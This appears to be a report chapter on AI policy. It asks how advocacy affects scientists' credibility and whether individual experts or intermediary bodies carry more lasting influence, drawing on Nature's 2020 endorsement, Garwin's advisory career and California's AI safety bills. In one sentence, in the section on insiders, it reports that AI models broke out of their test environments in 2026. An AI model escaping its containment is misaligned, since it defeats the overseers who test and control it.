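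The same team then investigated why nuclear power was different. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) gave 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions only gave information, some added a mild proposal such as posters about hand washing, and some added a contentious one such as compulsory yearly flu shots. The flu-shot proposal lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, a small effect of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. But both proposals on severe weather raised his credibility by a similar amount, as did the mild proposal on climate change. Readers who thought he wanted to serve the public trusted him more. *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) later fixed errors in the data, and every significant result stood.

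So the public seems to object to particular positions more than to advocacy itself. The Dutch experiment by van Sebille and colleagues supports this. They gave 996 people a text about replacing garden tiles with plants, in which a professor either stayed neutral or urged readers to get rid of their tiles. Readers found the professor slightly more credible in the second version, mainly because the professor seemed more sensitive. But few people object to garden plants, and the researchers wanted to repeat the test on a more divisive topic. Even on this topic, readers who worried little about climate change rated the advocate somewhat lower than the neutral author.

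Protest damages a scientist's credibility more than milder forms of public engagement. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with American adults. In the first, with 491 people, a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians scored 5.44 out of 7 for competence, against 5.65 for one who gave lectures and interviews. The second, with 636 people, compared a scientist who had been arrested while blocking freight trains with one who only taught and did research. The arrested scientist was rated 5.42 for expertise, against 6.24 for the other, a medium-sized difference of 0.63 standard deviations. Trust in the arrested scientist's findings was 0.54 standard deviations lower, and trust in the whole field was 0.25 lower.

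Each participant in these experiments read about both kinds of scientist, which may have exaggerated the difference between them. The arrested scientist still scored well above the middle of the scale. Notably, one person's decision also somewhat reduced trust in colleagues who had neither taken part nor been consulted.

Samuel Finnerty and colleagues reviewed the research on climate scientists and found no consistent evidence that advocacy either strengthens or undermines credibility, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. This would be expected if the effect depends on what scientists ask for and how they ask. Signing a statement about AI risk that proposes no policy is close to Wilson's general call for action, which did not harm credibility, while demanding a ban on a popular product is more like calling for compulsory flu shots.

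### What party politics costs

Endorsing a political candidate is riskier still. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. The following summer, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* and showed half of them a summary of the endorsement. The other half read about the journal's new visual design.

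Among Trump supporters, *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden lowered the belief that the journal is well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and the belief that it is unbiased by 0.63. Both effects are far larger than any that Kotcher or Beall found. Zhang then offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. In the control group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for *Nature*'s article, and the endorsement cut that share by 14 percentage points. The endorsement did little to improve Biden supporters' opinion of the journal, and it did not measurably change opinions of the candidates in either group.

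Trump supporters also lost some trust in American scientists generally, rating them 0.13 standard deviations lower for being informed and 0.16 lower for being unbiased. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran the analysis on Zhang's data and confirmed the damage to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists as a group. Zhang questioned each person only once, and nobody has measured how long either effect lasts.

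*Nature*'s very strong reputation did not protect it when it took sides in an election, and a boundary organization that did so could presumably expect the same. An individual AI expert's warning may begin to sound partisan even when the expert avoids politics. The response to Coxon's warning already split partly along party lines. If that division deepens, Zhang's results will be a better guide than Kotcher's.

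### Four roles for a scientist

The political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). The table applies them to the case of an official considering whether companies should need a licence to build the most capable AI models.

| Role | What the scientist does |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research on what the models can do and leaves the official to find it |
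| Science arbiter | Answers the official's factual questions, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and gives no view on licences |
| Issue advocate | Argues for licences, or against them |
| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Sets out licences, liability, compulsory testing and inaction, with the likely results of each |

Pielke thinks the first two roles suit questions on which people share values and the science is fairly certain. People in a building with a tornado approaching all want to survive, so they mainly need a forecast. When values clash or uncertainty is high, more facts will not settle the question, and a scientist has to choose between advocating and brokering. AI risk is such a question, because people disagree about how much danger to accept in return for new medicines or economic growth. Pielke most strongly criticizes scientists who advocate while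 claiming only to report the science. He also expects honest brokering to come more often from a group with varied views than from one person, which is an argument for boundary organizations.

Post and Bienzeisler tested a style of advice close to the honest broker's in three disputes: closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves that come near homes. For each dispute, about 2,000 Germans read a news item quoting a professor. In one version, the professor said that the findings proved what politicians must do (the "epistocrat" style). In the other, the professor drew the same conclusion but added that it was one argument among several and that society should debate it. On flights and wolves, the second style raised trust in the professor by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. On schools it made no clear difference. The gains were generally largest among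 people who opposed the professor's recommendation.

The professor who served as their honest broker still made a recommendation, though, so the extra trust came from candour about the limits of the findings, which an issue advocate can also offer. Being open about uncertainty does not seem to reduce trust, either. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source. AI experts who leave out their doubts to sound convincing may therefore be giving up accuracy without gaining trust.

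The usual reply to Pielke is that a scientist who declines to comment on a policy leaves the decision to people who are less reticent, which in practice favours whatever would have happened anyway. In AI, that means continued development at a pace the companies choose. Michael Nelson, a philosopher, and John Vucetich, an ecologist, argued in 2009 that scientists are citizens first and have a duty to advocate, provided they do it openly and with reasons. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that in most countries the majority want scientists to be more involved in policymaking. In one US survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates.

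Silence does have consequences, as the reply argues, but that does not show that speaking is always worth the risk. An expert who has stayed out of politics for years may be the only person both parties will listen to in a crisis. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, notes that advocacy may also lead other scientists to doubt a colleague's objectivity, and only they can judge the research. An AI researcher who loses colleagues' respect also loses the corroboration that made Coxon's warning spread so widely.

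### Whom the public trusts on AI

In surveys, university researchers have a modest lead in public confidence. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, with about half of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in each. Technology companies ranked somewhat lower, and Facebook ranked last. In 2023 the University of Queensland and KPMG published a survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries that also found more confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organizations than in governments and businesses.

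On AI, Americans trust the government no more than they trust companies. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed shared each of these doubts. An independent scientist can benefit from both kinds of distrust, and so could a body that both sides helped to run.

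These surveys are an imperfect guide to when people believe an expert, because they measure whom people trust to build or control AI, not whom they believe about its dangers. They also all predate the warnings of 2026. Legislators have their own reasons for believing someone, and surveys of whom they trust on AI are hard to find.

### When experts of equal rank disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In late 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in 2023 that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that the language models of the time were not on a path to human-level intelligence, and that engineers would design safe goals into any system that could reach it. Hinton and Bengio expect systems to acquire dangerous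 goals that nobody designed. The disagreement is about how future machines will behave, so the shared prize does not help settle it.

Listening to both sides doesn't necessarily help either. In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought it did before the debate, and almost as many did afterward.

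An official facing such a split can find a famous name for either side, and will probably find one for the side they already prefer. Post and Bienzeisler's results suggest this, since in all three disputes respondents' policy preferences predicted their trust in the professor much better than the professor's style of advice did. A real case arose in California in 2024, when the legislature passed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li and two other academics to lead a group that would advise on what to do instead. Newsom had other reasons for the veto, including heavy lobbying, and expert opinion did not force the choice either way.

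One remedy is to count opinions across the field. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. By comparison, LeCun's confidence was unusual, while Hinton's estimate was above the median but far from eccentric. These numbers may have changed, since AI has advanced a great deal since then. Researchers who are good at building neural networks are also not obviously good at forecasting their effects on society, so averaging their guesses may not remove the errors they share.

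### Insiders and former insiders

Employees of AI companies know the most about the newest models, often months before anyone outside sees them, but their salaries and shares depend on the company's success. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people trust university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, and that speakers gain trust when they appear to argue against their own interest. People often suspect the motives of university scientists too. *There is not one public*, a study of American audiences, cites a 2016 Pew report in which only 23% of adults thought that concern for the public interest influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

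Listeners tend to believe an employee who warns that a model is dangerous and to discount the same employee's statement that a model is safe, even if the evidence for both is equally good. The discount is a sensible precaution against salesmanship, but it means that accurate reassurance from insiders has little value unless someone independent can check it. The same problem arises in advisory bodies, some of whose members work for technology firms.

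People who have left a company no longer need its approval, though some keep shares in it or go on to start a rival or a campaign. Their inside knowledge goes out of date. What Daniel Kokotajlo saw at OpenAI was more than two years old when the company's models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. How managers weigh a launch date against a safety test probably changes less from year to year than what the models can do, so David Robinson's account of launches may stay useful for longer than a description of any particular system. An official can reasonably ask a former employee when they last saw what they are describing, and give less weight to old observations about the technology than to old observations about the company.

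### From the public to officials

The experiments apply only partly to AI experts and officials. Almost all the participants were members of the public in the United States, Germany or the Netherlands who read about a stranger once and answered within minutes. An official may meet the same expert many times and can ask staff or rival experts for a second opinion. Zhang's results suggest that prior expectations matter. Among Trump supporters, those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. An official who already knows that Bengio favours regulation should react less, positively or negatively, to hearing it again.

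Climate scientists speak for a field with an established consensus and decades of measurements. AI researchers who predict catastrophe are forecasting something that has never happened, and they contradict one another. Hearing that experts disagree probably makes people a little less willing to accept a message, even if they still trust the person delivering it. But views on AI have had less time than views on climate change to divide along party lines, so people who would ignore a climatologist may still listen to an AI expert.

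People can also believe an expert without acting on the advice. The Dutch readers who found the professor urging action more credible were no more inclined to dig up their tiles. Officials who believe an expert may still have to wait for one of Kingdon's policy windows before they can act.

None of these researchers compared a named scientist with an institution giving identical advice. Eos noted this gap in Kotcher's work in 2016, and Zhang's study included an institution but no individual. The closest evidence is a remark in *They never appear on TV*, which asked people in South Africa and Germany what makes a prominent scientist trustworthy. One respondent would have trusted a panel much more, because "you can fool the average person, but you cannot fool your peers". This is one person's opinion, but it fairly states the theory behind boundary organizations. A lone expert gets that scrutiny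 from peers only when colleagues are willing to speak up.

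## How long does influence carried by one person last?

Even an expert whom officials fully trust will eventually retire, change jobs or die, and the officials will leave their posts too, often sooner. Influence that depends on a working relationship between two people ends when either of them leaves, unless somebody has turned the advice into something more permanent.

### What goes and what stays

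The American physicist Richard Garwin, who died in May 2025 at 97, helped design the first hydrogen bomb and spent much of his life advising governments. According to *Remembering Richard Garwin* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025), he spent every other Friday in the science office of the Obama White House. Its senior staff saved up the technical questions that none of them could answer in the previous two weeks, and he could usually answer them all in an afternoon. Nobody could have written that ability down for a successor.

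Garwin also had the trust of particular people. In 1996 he joined a panel of American and Russian scientists that advised both presidents on surplus plutonium from dismantled weapons. The Russian chairman, Evgeny Velikhov, had worked with him on arms control for years. The Russian team's trust in Garwin helped the two sides agree on eight of the nine disputed points by June 1997. A replacement who knew as much about plutonium would have had to earn that trust from the beginning. A replacement for an AI expert would likewise have to learn whom to call at each company and which test results to doubt.

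Advice lasts longer when other people adopt it. Garwin left behind reports on plutonium and nuclear policy, as well as younger scientists he had trained in JASON, an independent group that studies technical questions for the US government. An expert's influence can also last through an institution they helped found. The scientists who advised President Eisenhower helped create NASA in 1958, and it is still running.

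A rule can outlive the person who campaigned for it. William Shurcliff, who helped run an electron accelerator at Harvard, started a citizens' league in 1967 to oppose the sonic booms of supersonic airliners. In 1972 the Federal Aviation Administration banned commercial jets from causing sonic booms over land. The ban was still in force when Shurcliff died in 2006, and it lasted until at least 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it. A rule about AI could last as long but be useless for most of that time, because a test written for one generation of models may reveal little about the next.

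### Lobbyists and star scientists

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly an AI adviser's influence fades, but economists have studied similar losses in other fields. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied former congressional staff who became lobbyists in Washington. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who used to work for that senator loses the connection but keeps the same policy knowledge, so any sudden fall in the lobbyist's revenue indicates what the connection was worth. Revenue fell by 24% immediately. The loss was long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior.

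An AI adviser could lose access in the same way, through an election in which AI played no part. The 24% fall in revenue can't be applied directly to advisers, because it measures what clients will pay for, which is partly access, and nobody knows how much the lobbyists changed any law. The lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue, presumably because they had other contacts and skills. An adviser might lose nearly all their influence if they depend on one minister, but very little if both main parties respect them.

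Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by their words and subject headings to find the 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked. They then compared those fields with about 31,000 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

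After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, relative to the comparison fields. People who had never written with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years this increase fully offset the decline. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the field before. Their papers were more likely than usual to become very highly cited, and few of the additional papers built on the star's work.

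The stars probably did not keep rivals out deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal medical research grants, and another three edited journals. The economists think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They also found signs that fewer newcomers arrived where the star's collaborators controlled more of the funding, but those differences were often too uncertain to rely on.

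Even a leading scientist's close co-authors did less in the field without that person, which is a reason to be wary of relying on trained successors for advice on AI. The newcomers' success suggests that if officials always call the same two or three celebrated researchers, other people with better or newer ideas may not come forward.

But policy advice differs from scientific papers, because a scientific field can draw on thousands of potential entrants, while a ministry that loses its one trusted adviser may have nobody to call. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to sciences in which expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams, and research on the largest AI models fits that description. Death is also an unusual kind of departure, since a living person can gain influence by leaving, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

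### Garwin and the President's Science Advisory Committee

An individual's independence can harm the organization they belong to. Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It had 18 scientists and engineers, and the president's science adviser chaired it. Members served staggered four-year terms, according to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* (1974), so they did not all leave at once.

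The committee was designed to survive the loss of any member, but the president could abolish it. It reported to the president, often in confidence. Scientists outside the government had no comparable power over it, so it lacked the dual accountability of a boundary organization.

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic airliner, known as the SST. President Nixon ordered two reviews of the project in early 1969. For one of them, Garwin chaired a panel of outside experts, which recommended that the government end the contracts and withdraw its support. But that September Nixon decided to go ahead, and the White House kept the Garwin report secret (Primack and von Hippel, 1974, *The Supersonic Transport*).

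The science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had also privately opposed a government subsidy. In April 1970 he told a senator that he now shared the president's faith in American industry, and he wrote to a congressman that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the Garwin report was highly critical. He explained himself to another congressman by saying "I am a soldier".

DuBridge had mentioned the report in public, and several congressional committees then invited Garwin to testify. He told them that one SST would make as much airport noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. He also described how the FAA had relaxed its requirements each time Boeing failed to meet them. Garwin compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, who can work for one as long as he does not use information from another. He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress.

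The Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the SST in December 1970, and Congress ended the project the following year. Garwin was one of several people who helped end it. Shurcliff's league, which had about 4,000 members, had spent years sending newspapers maps of where the sonic booms would fall. Russell Train, who chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that a fleet of SSTs might damage the upper atmosphere. Environmentalists made the aircraft an issue in the 1970 congressional elections. Primack and von Hippel think Congress withdrew its support mainly because the money was needed elsewhere.

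Committee members were also arguing with the White House about missile defence. In 1969 several former science advisers and committee members testified against Nixon's plan for an anti-missile system. Some current members had asked DuBridge whether they should resign before testifying. Garwin (2012) recalls in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* that DuBridge consulted the president and told them to stay, because Congress needed their personal views. White House staff were less tolerant. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote on a memo about missile defence, "We must get PSAC [the committee] out of strategy".

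In the autumn of 1972 the members met to discuss how to improve relations with the president, and learned there that they had lost their jobs. In January 1973 Nixon announced he was abolishing the White House science office as well. Most of its duties went to Guy Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation.

Garwin himself thought the conflict over missile defence "probably contributed" to Nixon's decision to disband the committee. Frank von Hippel, a younger physicist whom Garwin had encouraged, went further, writing in Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* that Nixon disbanded it "probably in significant part" because Garwin had gone public. Von Hippel co-wrote both the 1974 history and the 2025 tribute, so these accounts are not independent.

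Others who knew the White House or studied it blame older causes. Stever (2002), in *Tumult*, accepts that public dissent was an immediate reason but calls it simplistic to blame only the missile dispute. Under Kennedy, the National Security Council had enlarged its own staff and taken over much of the work on which the scientists had built their reputation. This left the scientists with broader subjects, such as food and the environment, where analysis settled fewer questions. The Vietnam War then further reduced the White House's confidence in them.

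Hamblin (2010), in *Science and Technology for Every Man, Woman, and Child*, similarly concludes from Zuoyue Wang's history of the committee that its influence had been falling since Kennedy and that it had suited mainly Eisenhower, who shared its doubts about expensive technology. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, recalled in a discussion published by The Harvard Crimson that Lyndon Johnson was already at odds with the scientists over space and the supersonic transport when he became president.

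The committee's abolition seems to have had more than one cause. Nixon kept the committee for more than two years after Garwin's testimony on the SST, and Garwin served to the end of his term. The 1973 reorganization also abolished two White House bodies that had no obvious part in the quarrel, the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness. But Stever remembered that the committee's name was anathema to the White House afterwards, which an administrative change would not explain. Most likely, three presidents had already lost interest in the committee's advice, and public dissent gave Nixon a reason to get rid of it.

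Public testimony by dissenting members helped to stop the SST after confidential advice had failed, but it also led to the loss of the committee, which had worked on pesticides, biological weapons and many other subjects. The damage might have been smaller if the committee had always been free to publish. It published some reports, including one on pesticides that endorsed Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, but its advice on missile defence and the Garwin report on the SST were secret. Members who thought the government was misleading the public on those subjects could correct the record only by speaking for themselves, and White House staff held that against the committee. An AI advisory body that reports only in confidence could face the same problem.

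Garwin's influence lasted much longer than the committee did. He remained a member of JASON until his death and served for 43 years on a National Academy of Sciences committee on arms control. His employer, IBM, let him spend up to a third of his time advising the government. Though a lone expert, he always had organizations to work through. White House science advice recovered more slowly. In *Presidential Science Advice* (Simmons, 1975), an insider compared it to a heart transplant that the patient had finally rejected. Congress re-established a White House science office in 1976, under President Ford. The first President Bush later added a new advisory council, but in von Hippel's view it never matched the early committee's influence.

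### An illustrative calculation

To illustrate the effect of turnover with invented numbers, suppose an adviser on AI has a one-in-three chance of leaving each year and an advisory body has a 5% chance of closing. If those chances stay constant, the adviser has about a 20% chance of still being in post after four years ((2/3)⁴), and the body has about an 81% chance of still being open (0.95⁴).

The assumptions roughly match history. Stever lists six presidential science advisers between 1957 and January 1973, an average of about two and a half years each, and a one-in-three annual chance of leaving implies an average of three. A 5% annual chance of closure implies that an organization lasts 20 years on average. Eisenhower's committee lasted about 15 years, and the Office of Technology Assessment lasted about 23 before Congress closed it. Both of these bodies closed, so a typical one may last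 longer, though a new AI body without established supporters may not.

However, whether a body stays open is a poor measure of its influence. The US AI safety institute, for example, has stayed open through changes of director. Suppose that, in each year it stays open, the body also has a 15% chance of losing its best experts and being unable to replace them, and a separate 15% chance of losing its freedom to publish.

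| What has to be true after four years | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser is still in post | (2/3)⁴ | 20% |
| The body is still open | 0.95⁴ | 81% |
| The body is open and has kept its experts | (0.95 × 0.85)⁴ | 43% |
| The body is open, has kept its experts and can still publish | (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85)⁴ | 22% |

On these numbers, the body's advantage almost disappears. But the calculation leaves out that real bodies can recover by hiring new experts or winning back the right to publish.

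The calculation also treats influence as all or nothing. If a former adviser keeps a quarter of their influence, the expected share left after four years is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 40%. If the weakened body's past reports also keep a quarter of its influence, its expected share is 42%. The comparison then depends mostly on how much of the advice others have already adopted.

Influence is more likely to last when several advisers carry it. If three advisers leave independently, there is a 48% chance that at least one is still in post after four years. But advisers often leave together, because a new government tends to replace its predecessor's advisers all at once and can also close the advisory body.

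Influence can also be missing while everything on the list is still in place. In a December 1969 letter, Garwin described Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for the national security adviser while three of the science committee's panels were studying the war. Cooper worked in the building where the committee met but learned of the committee only after he had left for another job.

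## Do experts have more effect when an intermediary stands behind them?

Chester Cooper and the scientists studying Vietnam worked in the same building, and they might have helped each other if somebody had introduced them. People who make such introductions for a living call the work boundary spanning. *Boundary spanning at the science–policy interface* (Bednarek, Wyborn and colleagues, 2018) defines it as "work to enable exchange between the production and use of knowledge", done to inform decisions in a specific context. Its 18 authors met at a workshop in 2017 and worked mostly on environmental policy. In their experience, people can rarely do this work alongside a full research career, so most who do it are full-time intermediaries.

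They also distinguish boundary spanning from similar jobs. Boundary spanners keep talking to officials to learn which results the officials could use, whereas science communicators explain results that already exist. Boundary spanners also try to set out several options, like Pielke's honest broker, rather than seek a particular outcome as an advocate does. COMPASS, an American non-profit, coaches scientists to answer politicians who ask "what should we do?" by explaining what would probably follow from each choice.

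The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, run by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, has a routine for connecting researchers with congressional offices. A staff member visits an office and asks what it is working on and what evidence it lacks. The staff then search a network of researchers for people who know the subject. They train the researchers in how Congress works and how to avoid lobbying, and give them notes on the office, including topics to stay away from. They sit in on the meeting and afterwards send the office whatever it asked for. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten offices in a pilot made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analyses.

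An aide drafting a bill on AI safety testing might want to know whether anyone can reliably measure a model's ability to help build a weapon. A good intermediary would find people who have run such tests, including one who thinks the tests are poor.

### A trial in the US Congress

Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the programme on Congress in 2019 (*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, 2021). They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the programme or to a control group that received only publicly available research materials. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to ordinary training materials. All the work concerned policy on children and families.

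The team then read the bills that these offices introduced over the next six months. Of 405 bills on children and families, 108 contained language about research, such as a statistic, a reference to a study or a call for a new one. Offices in the programme were about 23% more likely than control offices to introduce a bill with such language, though no more likely to introduce bills on children and families. Their staff also rated research 7% more valuable for understanding problems. Contact with policymakers fell among researchers in the control group but not among those in the programme.

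Language about research in bills is a loose measure of research use, because a bill that calls for a study counts even if nobody read any research while drafting it. Crowley and Scott argue in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, that such language matters, because federal behavioural health bills that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. But an office with experienced staff may both cite more studies and pass more bills, so the citations may not explain the difference.

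The survey result is weaker. The team asked about three uses of research, and the programme did not change how much staff valued research for making a specific decision or for defending a position. If the programme had no effect, a difference as large as 7% would still occur about one time in 25. Crowley and Scott had also developed the programme they were testing.

Shannon Guillot-Wright moved to the Washington area to observe the programme. *Improving the influence of evidence in policy creation* (Guillot-Wright and Oliver, 2022) reports on 24 meetings between researchers and congressional staff and on interviews with both groups. Neither author helped design or run the programme, although both also co-authored the trial. Most participants liked the programme, but some congressional staff found the meetings overwhelming because so many researchers came, and one researcher wondered whether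 the material sent afterwards "just sort of disappears into the ether of the Hill".

Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no evidence of the long-term relationships that the programme had set out to create between researchers and congressional staff. The programme's own staff became the contacts instead, because they arranged the meetings, answered the emails and passed on the papers. One congressional aide had heard nothing more from the researchers but was still in touch with the programme. This arrangement may suit officials, who can keep up with one contact more easily than with dozens of professors, and the connection does not end when a particular professor loses interest.

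### Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured what officials did, which is a harder test than what they wrote. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that holds a training convention for mayors after each election. From 1,818 mayors attending in late 2016, they randomly chose 881 to invite to an extra session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A Brazilian instructor spent 45 minutes describing the letters, presenting trials in which the letters had raised tax payments, and taking questions. Each mayor left with a short printed brief.

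About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the towns without knowing which mayors had been invited. Attending the session raised the chance that a town used reminder letters by about 10 percentage points, and 32% of towns in the control group used them. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 20 points. The average effect across all the invited mayors, including those who stayed away, was about 4 points. Tax officials in the towns of mayors who attended also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked, so the information had spread beyond the mayors.

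Unlike licences for AI developers, reminder letters are cheap and nobody campaigns against them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the research itself mattered, since a recommendation from the same host without the research might have worked as well. All the invited mayors had the same trusted host, so the experiment cannot show how much the host's reputation mattered.

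Another of their experiments, with 764 Brazilian officials, suggests that officials do weigh evidence for themselves. The officials gave up lottery tickets to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes, and on average they changed their estimates more when the study was larger. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

### How long the effects lasted, and what they were compared with

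The Brazilian effect was still visible after more than a year, but the mayors were then halfway through the same four-year term. The congressional trial followed offices for about six months within a single Congress. Neither experiment lasted until an election, so neither shows whether advice through an intermediary survives a change of government better than advice from one person.

Neither experiment included a lone expert who visited officials without help. The nearest comparison comes from email trials. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, a trial in which researchers emailed policy briefs to thousands of US state legislators, found that about 3% clicked on the link in the first message and 16 legislators asked for a consultation. The Pennsylvania State group did better with a more persistent method. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023),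 Scott, Collier and colleagues sent 3,034 state legislators up to 75 short fact sheets during the pandemic. Each came from a named researcher and covered a subject that legislative staff had been asking about. These legislators posted 24% more social media messages about COVID-19 that used research language than 1,016 others who got no emails. But each mailing led on average to only two real exchanges between a researcher and an office.

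The control offices in the congressional trial received similar material. The 23% difference in bills is therefore roughly the effect of adding people who came to ask questions and then stayed in touch.

One person can be persuasive with an organization's backing. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center how he briefed about 75 legislators in a southern US state on four bills each, drawn at random from a set of 16. He gave the briefings on behalf of a caucus, a group that legislators had organized around a shared interest. Scott, Collier and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind in which a neutral technical briefing made legislators 60% more likely to support a bill.

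### Two AI safety bills in California

California offers a rough before-and-after comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote bills on the safety of the most advanced AI models that reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024 and 2025. Individual experts argued over the 2024 bill, SB 1047, in letters and newspapers, and Newsom vetoed it. He signed the 2025 bill, SB 53, after a group of experts he had convened published a report.

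SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued those who did not. In an August 2024 letter, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that it would harm small developers and university research. In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the most advanced models "could give the public a false sense of security" (Tech Policy Press, *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*).

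The same day, Newsom announced an advisory group led by Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had 23 authors, mostly from Stanford and Berkeley, including Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who had criticized the attention given to extinction. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

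Wiener then rewrote SB 53, and his office listed the provisions that drew on the working group (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, also the source for the absence of an endorsement). Much of what the group recommended had also been in the vetoed bill.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
| Reports of safety incidents | Yes, from developers | Recommended, from developers and users | Yes, from developers and the public |
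| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
| Checks by outsiders | Yearly audits | Recommended outside evaluation | Developers state how far they used outside evaluators |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Not among its principles | No |
| Duty of care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | Not among its principles | No |

SB 53 included whistleblower protection by February 2025, before the working group had published its draft report. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents were added in July, after the final report. But SB 1047 is an obvious alternative source for both duties, so the timing does not prove that the experts influenced the law. The provision most likely to have come from the report is a small one that lets members of the public, not just developers, report incidents.

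The legislature did not adopt everything the working group proposed. The group described its approach as "trust but verify", and the law is weaker on verification. Wiener added compulsory audits to SB 53 during the summer, but they were removed before the final vote. The Act took effect in January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the Act provides for civil penalties, which the attorney general enforces.

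Too much else changed between the two bills to conclude that a working group succeeded where famous scientists had failed. SB 53 asked for far less, with no shutdown requirement or duty of care. By 2025 the largest AI companies were already publishing their own safety plans. Anthropic, which had offered only qualified support for SB 1047, backed SB 53, while other companies and investors warned about a patchwork of state laws, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules, which left states free to regulate. Newsom had also vetoed SB 1047 and promised something better.

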